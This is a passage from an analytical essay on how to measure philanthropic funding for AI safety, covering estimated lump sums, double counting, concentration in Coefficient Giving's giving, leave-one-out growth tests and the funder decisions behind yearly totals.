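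Trace fills gaps with lump sums, single entries that each stand for a year of unlisted grants. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent grants, publishes no yearly totals. Manifund notes that Trace estimates the fund's giving at $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. Manifund also notes that individual grants make up only 9% of the $47 million Trace records for the fund in total. The fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million.

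The 67% rise from $15 million to $25 million is mostly a compiler's judgement. The fund's grants through Manifund's own platform rose from $1.75 million in 2025 to $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026. This is evidence of growth, but these grants are only about a ninth of the estimated money. Leaving lump sums out of the total would miss most of the fund's giving, so it is better to include them and also publish the growth rate without them.

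Software assigns most of Trace's cause tags, and errors in them distort a trend only if the error rate changes. It could easily have changed around mid-2025, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing descriptions for most grants, leaving the software less text to work from. Running a new model over the whole database could also change the tags for every past year at once, so users need to save the tags along with the amounts.

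The outside count smooths its yearly totals with an exponential moving average, which mixes each year's total with the previous average:

average(t) = 0.4 × total(t) + 0.6 × average(t−1)

This evens out large multi-year grants, but it also carries mistakes forward. The Future Fund's $32 million adds $12.8 million to the average for 2022, $7.7 million for 2023 and $4.6 million for 2024, more than a year after the fund closed.

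Overlap matters less for the whole field than for individual funders. Manifund's digest puts its listed funders' expected giving in 2026 at $1.85 billion. Identifiable overlaps come to about $17 million, or 1% of that total, even if all of BlueDot's $11 million originally came from Coefficient Giving. Including the $29 million that Moskovitz gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which may be part of Coefficient Giving's figure, raises the share to 2.5%. But the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund supplied 39% of the $7.05 million that moved through Manifund's platform by 1 November, so overlap could badly distort a chart of small funders.

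### Spending that the lists miss

Spending by AI companies on their own safety teams is probably the largest gap. The outside count put this at about $32 million a year for four companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture), with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This figure is the guessed size of each team times a typical salary, doubled to cover benefits, computing and other costs. Including it would have added 40% to the $80 million from funders in 2023. It is far too old to use for 2026, because it is based on Anthropic having 164 employees.

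Some company support comes as computing power rather than cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year at NVIDIA's valuation, but researchers might have bought less computing if given cash.

Governments also pay for AI safety work, sometimes together with the same philanthropists. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of that coming from Open Philanthropy. If a total already includes Open Philanthropy's grants, the programme adds only $15 million to it.

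Contributions to Britain's Alignment Project are harder to separate. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also contributed, but the coalition doesn't publish their shares. Recording the £27 million when it reaches the 60 projects avoids double counting only if the compiler can also remove those shares from the two funders' own totals, which isn't possible when a total is a lump-sum estimate.

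Several private funders publish too little for anyone to build a yearly series. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the $200 million figure for 2026 comes from hiring materials it has since removed. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, and the Astralis Foundation's website gives no totals. These three funders and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund together account for $440 million, or 24%, of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026.

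Announcements can't safely fill such gaps. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this giving seems not to have happened and that the statement is no longer on the fund's website.

Recipients' accounts can also reveal gifts that donors don't list, such as the $15.6 million that an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2021. Adding up recipients' income would also avoid most double counting between funders, as long as recipients don't regrant the money. The person who compiled the earlier totals that Rubens updated considered this approach but found the data much harder to get than expected.

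### New funders and false growth

When a compiler discovers a funder, the funder's grants enter the series in the first year with data, even if it had already been giving for years. The missing earlier years count as zero, so the chart shows funding growing when only the coverage has improved.

Manifund's digest leaves 2025 blank for two funders. It lists about $100 million in expected giving from Astralis for 2026, but Astralis had already given more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The GTR AI Safety Fund first appears in 2026, with about $10 million, because it launched that September, but the German foundation behind it has supported organisations since 2023. The digest's zero for the OpenAI Foundation in 2025 is accurate, so the foundation's expected $250 million would be real growth if the money arrives.

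The table shows three ways of comparing the digest's columns, in millions of dollars.

| Funders included | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 566 | 1,852 | 227% |
| All except the two with no 2025 figure | 566 | 1,742 | 208% |
| Only those with giving recorded in both years | 566 | 1,436 | 154% |

The last row removes the false growth but also the funders that started from zero, so it is too strict as a measure of the field. The middle row is the fairest of the three because it keeps those funders. But it compares money already given with money funders expect to give, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general.

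Expected totals also change quickly. An earlier edition of Manifund's digest put BlueDot's 2026 grants at $4 million, while the November figure was $11 million. A compiler should therefore record when each funder began giving, when its data begin and when each estimate was made. If a funder began giving before its data begin, its grants should count toward the yearly total but not toward the growth rate for its first year in the series.

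## How one funder's decisions shape the total

Coefficient Giving gives so much that its decisions largely determine the total for the whole field. The eight funders with a 2025 figure above zero in Manifund's digest gave about $566 million together, of which Coefficient Giving gave $409 million (72%).

### How concentrated the funding is

The Herfindahl index measures how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for funders. It is the sum of the squared shares:

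H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one funder's share of the total. H is 1 if a single funder gives everything, and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. The table shows the calculation of H for 2025, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 0.722 | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 0.106 | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 0.062 | 0.004 |
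| Macroscopic | 30 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Three smaller funders | 17 | 0.030 | under 0.001 |
| Total | 566 | 1 | 0.54 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (H) is 0.54, three times the threshold of 0.18 that the 2023 US merger guidelines set for a highly concentrated market. Dividing 1 by H gives 1.85, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same index. Nearly all of the index comes from Coefficient Giving's share, so errors in the smaller funders' figures hardly affect it.

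The known overlap in the table is only about $1.75 million, which the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund's platform. The table's omissions, Astralis and the Future of Life Institute, are larger. Even if Astralis gave $30 million in 2025 and all of the institute's $26.7 million went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would fall only to 66% and the index to 0.45.

Counting donors instead of grantmakers makes a bigger difference. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Nobody has published that split for AI alone, but if other donors also supplied a fifth of the money for AI, Good Ventures gave about $327 million, or 58% of the table's total.

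In Manifund's expected figures for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share is 54% and the concentration index is 0.33, about what it would be if three funders gave equal amounts. Coefficient Giving's funding would more than double, but other funders' combined giving would grow faster.

### Growth without the largest funder

A leave-one-out test recalculates a result after removing one contributor. If growth disappears without Coefficient Giving, the total is mainly a record of that funder's giving.

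From 2024 to 2025, the funder's stated commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose by 109%, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total fell by about 15% and the Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell from roughly $5.5 million to $1.2 million. Combined giving by these two, the only other funders in the comparison, fell by 22%, so any growth in the three-funder total came from the one funder.

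Including two more funders changes the result. Longview's $60 million for 2025 was more than double its 2024 figure, according to a staff member cited by Manifund, so the table uses an assumed $30 million for 2024. The Future of Life Institute's audited grants, which cover all its causes, more than tripled.

| Other funders included | Growth of the others | Growth with Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
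| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund | −22% | +81% |
| The same two and Longview | +26% | +83% |
| The same three and the Future of Life Institute | +47% | +88% |

The right-hand column barely changes, even though the rest of the field ranges from clear decline to strong growth. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which of these happened.

For earlier years, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* has 2023 figures for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A later update added 2024 figures of $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million, respectively. The next table combines these figures with the 2022 estimates used earlier, which leave out the FTX Future Fund. The table's 2024–2025 row includes Longview but not the Future of Life Institute, and its last row covers the eight funders that gave in both 2025 and 2026.

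| Period | Largest funder | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | −36% | +95% | −11% |
| 2023 to 2024 | +38% | −50% | +1% |
| 2024 to 2025 | +109% | +26% | +83% |
| 2025 to 2026, expected | +144% | +177% | +154% |

The rows use different sources and definitions, so joining them into one series would be a mistake. In the first two periods, funding from the largest funder and funding from the others moved in opposite directions, and the changes largely cancelled out in the total.

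The 95% rise in 2023 depends on leaving out the FTX Future Fund. If its $32 million in promises is counted in 2022, funding from the others instead fell by 31% in 2023. The 50% fall in 2024 is probably too steep, because it uses a total of $19.86 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose own chart shows $41 million. Applying the same AI share to the $41 million reduces the fall to 9%.

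The last row uses forecasts, including Longview's withdrawn $200 million target. On these forecasts, 2026 would be the first year in the table when the rest of the field grew faster than Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, while both were growing. Without Longview, the rest would grow by 143%, almost exactly as fast as Coefficient Giving.

Removing a funder's row doesn't remove all of its money or influence. Open Philanthropy provided almost half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 and 2023, and Dustin Moskovitz paid for all the growth in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations.

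Other donors respond to what the largest funder does. Benjamin Todd, who helped evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, describes this in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. That round allocated over $19 million, against an initial target of $5 million to $15 million, partly because Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. If Good Ventures had kept funding them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund might have given less. The test therefore shows how much of the recorded growth came from each funder, but it can't show what the field would have received without the largest funder.

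### The decisions behind the turns

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have explained many of their decisions publicly, so readers can compare changes in the funding trend with dated events. The funder has linked some changes in its spending to specific decisions, while other links are inferred from timing.

**The higher bar after FTX.** In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and longtermist community-building. FTX's collapse had left many projects looking for money, and Open Philanthropy's own capital had shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Open Philanthropy kept its existing commitments and still made some urgent grants.

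The pause lasted until around the end of the year, when a higher standard for grants replaced it. To set the standard, Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, together with some that FTX's funders had made, and sorted them into tiers. They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy would spend if it funded everything above a given tier. Under the standard they chose, about 40% of the money from those 18 months would have qualified outright and another 30% under certain conditions, with a central estimate of 55% qualifying overall.

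The higher standard is a more plausible cause of the lower AI total in 2023 than the pause, which can't explain the drop alone because delaying a grant from December 2022 to February 2023 raises the 2023 total. Applying the 40% to 70% range to the $72.3 million listed for 2022 gives $29 million to $51 million, and the 2023 total of about $46 million falls within that range.

This link is an inference, and there is some evidence against it. The percentages covered all longtermist grants, and the figure for AI grants alone may have been different. Open Philanthropy also expected its overall longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because more good projects would apply. Without the two largest entries for 2022, the AI total didn't fall.

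Open Philanthropy's Berger blamed its slow spending in 2024 on trouble with hiring. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, moved to other work during the year, and Open Philanthropy tried but failed to hire a senior outsider to replace her. Berger also thought it had been slow to recognise that better AI models were making technical research more useful.

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave some areas of work, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that engaging with so many causes had taken too much of its leaders' time, and that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy. In the online discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that capital had come to feel almost infinite, and that they had wrongly assumed everything else was too.

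Some of the areas were related to AI, but the withdrawal was too small to change the overall funding trend. Ten percent of the $63.6 million in AI grants counted for 2024 is $6.4 million. Particular groups were affected much more. Todd estimated that organisations in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of philanthropic money for AI safety, and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round.

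*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* points out that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas that lost funding. A compiler therefore can't measure the cut directly. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding some work in these areas, including research on whether AI systems have moral status.

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy issued a call for proposals for technical safety research, planned to allocate at least $40 million, and simplified how it approved grants under the call. Its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving credits the call with contributing to the increase. If its broader total includes all of this giving, the $111 million increase accounts for about 60% of that total's rise from $168 million to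 $351 million.

Coefficient Giving approved grants faster in 2026. In March, Berger still thought that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to start new organisations takes more staff time than renewing grants to existing ones. By May, Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion to AI work. In September, it said it was on track to pass that figure and had committed $352 million in August.

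Coefficient Giving had also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving cites faster approval as one reason its giving rose, but doesn't estimate the effect. Larger grants clearly contributed too, because most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. The large August figure may reflect a few such grants. The three largest it describes total about $298 million, but it doesn't say in which month it approved each one.

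### Does the curve measure the field or the funder?

A sceptic can argue that the total mostly reflects one funder's beliefs, staff and assets. The sudden change in 2026 is good evidence for this. Between March and September, the funder's plans went from possibly modest growth to almost three times the previous year's commitments, and the number of capable researchers can't have tripled in that time.

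Staffing directly affects the total. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. In May 2026 it told prospective applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that leaving a post empty often delays that money by another year. By that estimate, hiring three people could add more to the yearly total than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a round.

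The funder's assets also matter. Its giving to other causes roughly indicates how much of the growth is specific to AI. The funder is on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It gave over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. The table uses rounded figures in millions of dollars and combines money directed with money committed.

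| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 670 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 500 | 650 | 1,000 |

Giving to causes other than AI rose by about 30% in 2025 and is expected to rise by about 54% in 2026. If AI giving had grown only at those rates, it would have risen by about $50 million in 2025 and $190 million in 2026. A little over a quarter of the growth in AI giving looks like part of a general increase that news about AI safety projects alone doesn't explain. The rest is specific to AI, but this comparison can't show whether it came from the funder's beliefs or from better projects.

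Beliefs can also change spending through the budget. When Open Philanthropy set its new standard after the FTX collapse, it estimated how much it could spend each year without running out of money for 20 to 50 years. With a real return of r and a horizon of T years, the constant yearly amount, as a share of the starting capital, is

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

A funder that earns a 5% return and spends all its assets in equal annual amounts would spend 5.5% of its starting assets each year over 50 years, 8.0% over 20 years, 13.0% over 10 years, or 23.1% over 5 years. Shortening its horizon from 20 years to 5 would nearly triple its annual spending without any new money or projects.

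Coefficient Giving has not said that it uses the formula this way. But Berger wrote in March 2025 that it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as AI advanced. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, Cari Tuna said she and Moskovitz were approaching a spend-down rate, a pace that would use up their fortune in their lifetimes. That pace depends on their wealth, how many years they plan for, and the state of the field.

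The funder arguably had good reasons to change its mind. More capable models made some safety research possible for the first time, because researchers could test predicted dangers on real systems. The field also had more people to fund. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes about 100 at a time. In late 2024, Todd thought the field had grown faster than its funding. If so, the later increase was partly catching up with that growth.

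The growth of other funders supports this reply. Longview and the Future of Life Institute also gave more in 2025, and neither needs Coefficient Giving's staff to approve its grants, so one organisation's internal decisions aren't the whole explanation. But these funders see the same AI progress, and some of their donors may have become richer from it, so their growth doesn't show that better projects caused the increase.

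The best evidence of how one funder's decisions shape the total comes from years when the supply of good projects and the amount of funding moved in different directions. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy had many more good projects to choose from, but its listed AI grants fell. In 2024, Berger considered technical research increasingly fruitful, but Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to expand. In both cases, money and staff limited the total more than a lack of worthwhile projects did. In 2024, a shortage of good projects probably mattered too, since Favaloro found few excellent ones ready for funding.

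Since 2025, funding, the funder's urgency and the supply of good projects have all risen together, which makes the causes of the funding growth much harder to separate. Coefficient Giving says its urgency comes partly from shorter AI timelines, meaning earlier expected dates for transformative AI. The AI progress that shortened those timelines also made safety research more productive and drew more people into the field. A yearly total reflects only the combined effect of these changes.

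Coefficient Giving also helps create the projects it funds. Its grantmakers have encouraged Redwood Research, Epoch AI and other recipients to propose larger budgets, and through Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, it looks for people to found new organisations. A rise in good proposals can therefore result from its decision to spend more. Some of the 2026 increase is also preparation for a wave of new donors, which Coefficient Giving expects, and it wants organisations to be large enough to use their gifts well.

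A fixed standard would help separate these explanations. If the funder ranked all its 2022 and 2026 proposals on one scale, including those it rejected, it could report how much money the proposals above a given level requested each year. Growth in that amount would show a larger supply of good projects, while spending that grew because the funder accepted lower-ranked proposals would show a change in the funder. Open Philanthropy ranked its past grants this way after the FTX collapse but published few details, and the grants lists omit rejected proposals.

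### Many grants, few decisions

One organisation set the budget and the standard for the 200 or so technical grants from 2025, and issued the call that attracted many of the proposals. Grantmakers judged each proposal on its merits, but a change in the budget, the standard or the call affects all the grants at once. The grants are therefore not 200 separate judgements that AI safety deserves more money.

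Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If n observations have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about a common average as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. With 200 grants and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is 9.6. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2. More grants hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for these grants, so the values are only illustrations. But an analyst who treated the 200 grants as independent when the correlation was 0.1 would report a margin of error 4.6 times too small.

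This problem affects broader claims, such as that philanthropists have become more willing to fund AI safety. As evidence for such claims, the 200 grants are closer to one observation than to 200. The problem doesn't affect the total Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, which is a sum and involves no sampling.

A simple alternative is to count how many funders increased their giving. Of the five funders in the leave-one-out test for 2024 to 2025, three gave more and two gave less, which is weak evidence of a general increase. For 2026, Manifund expects all eight funders with recorded giving in 2025 to give more. If each funder were equally likely to give more or less, independently of the others, the chance of all eight giving more would be 1 in 256.

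The eight funders are not fully independent either. Moskovitz's money supports both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The Long-Term Future Fund's expected rise is also largely due to its closure. Even so, if these forecasts hold, increases at eight funders would be better evidence of a broad rise in funding than any number of grants from Coefficient Giving alone.
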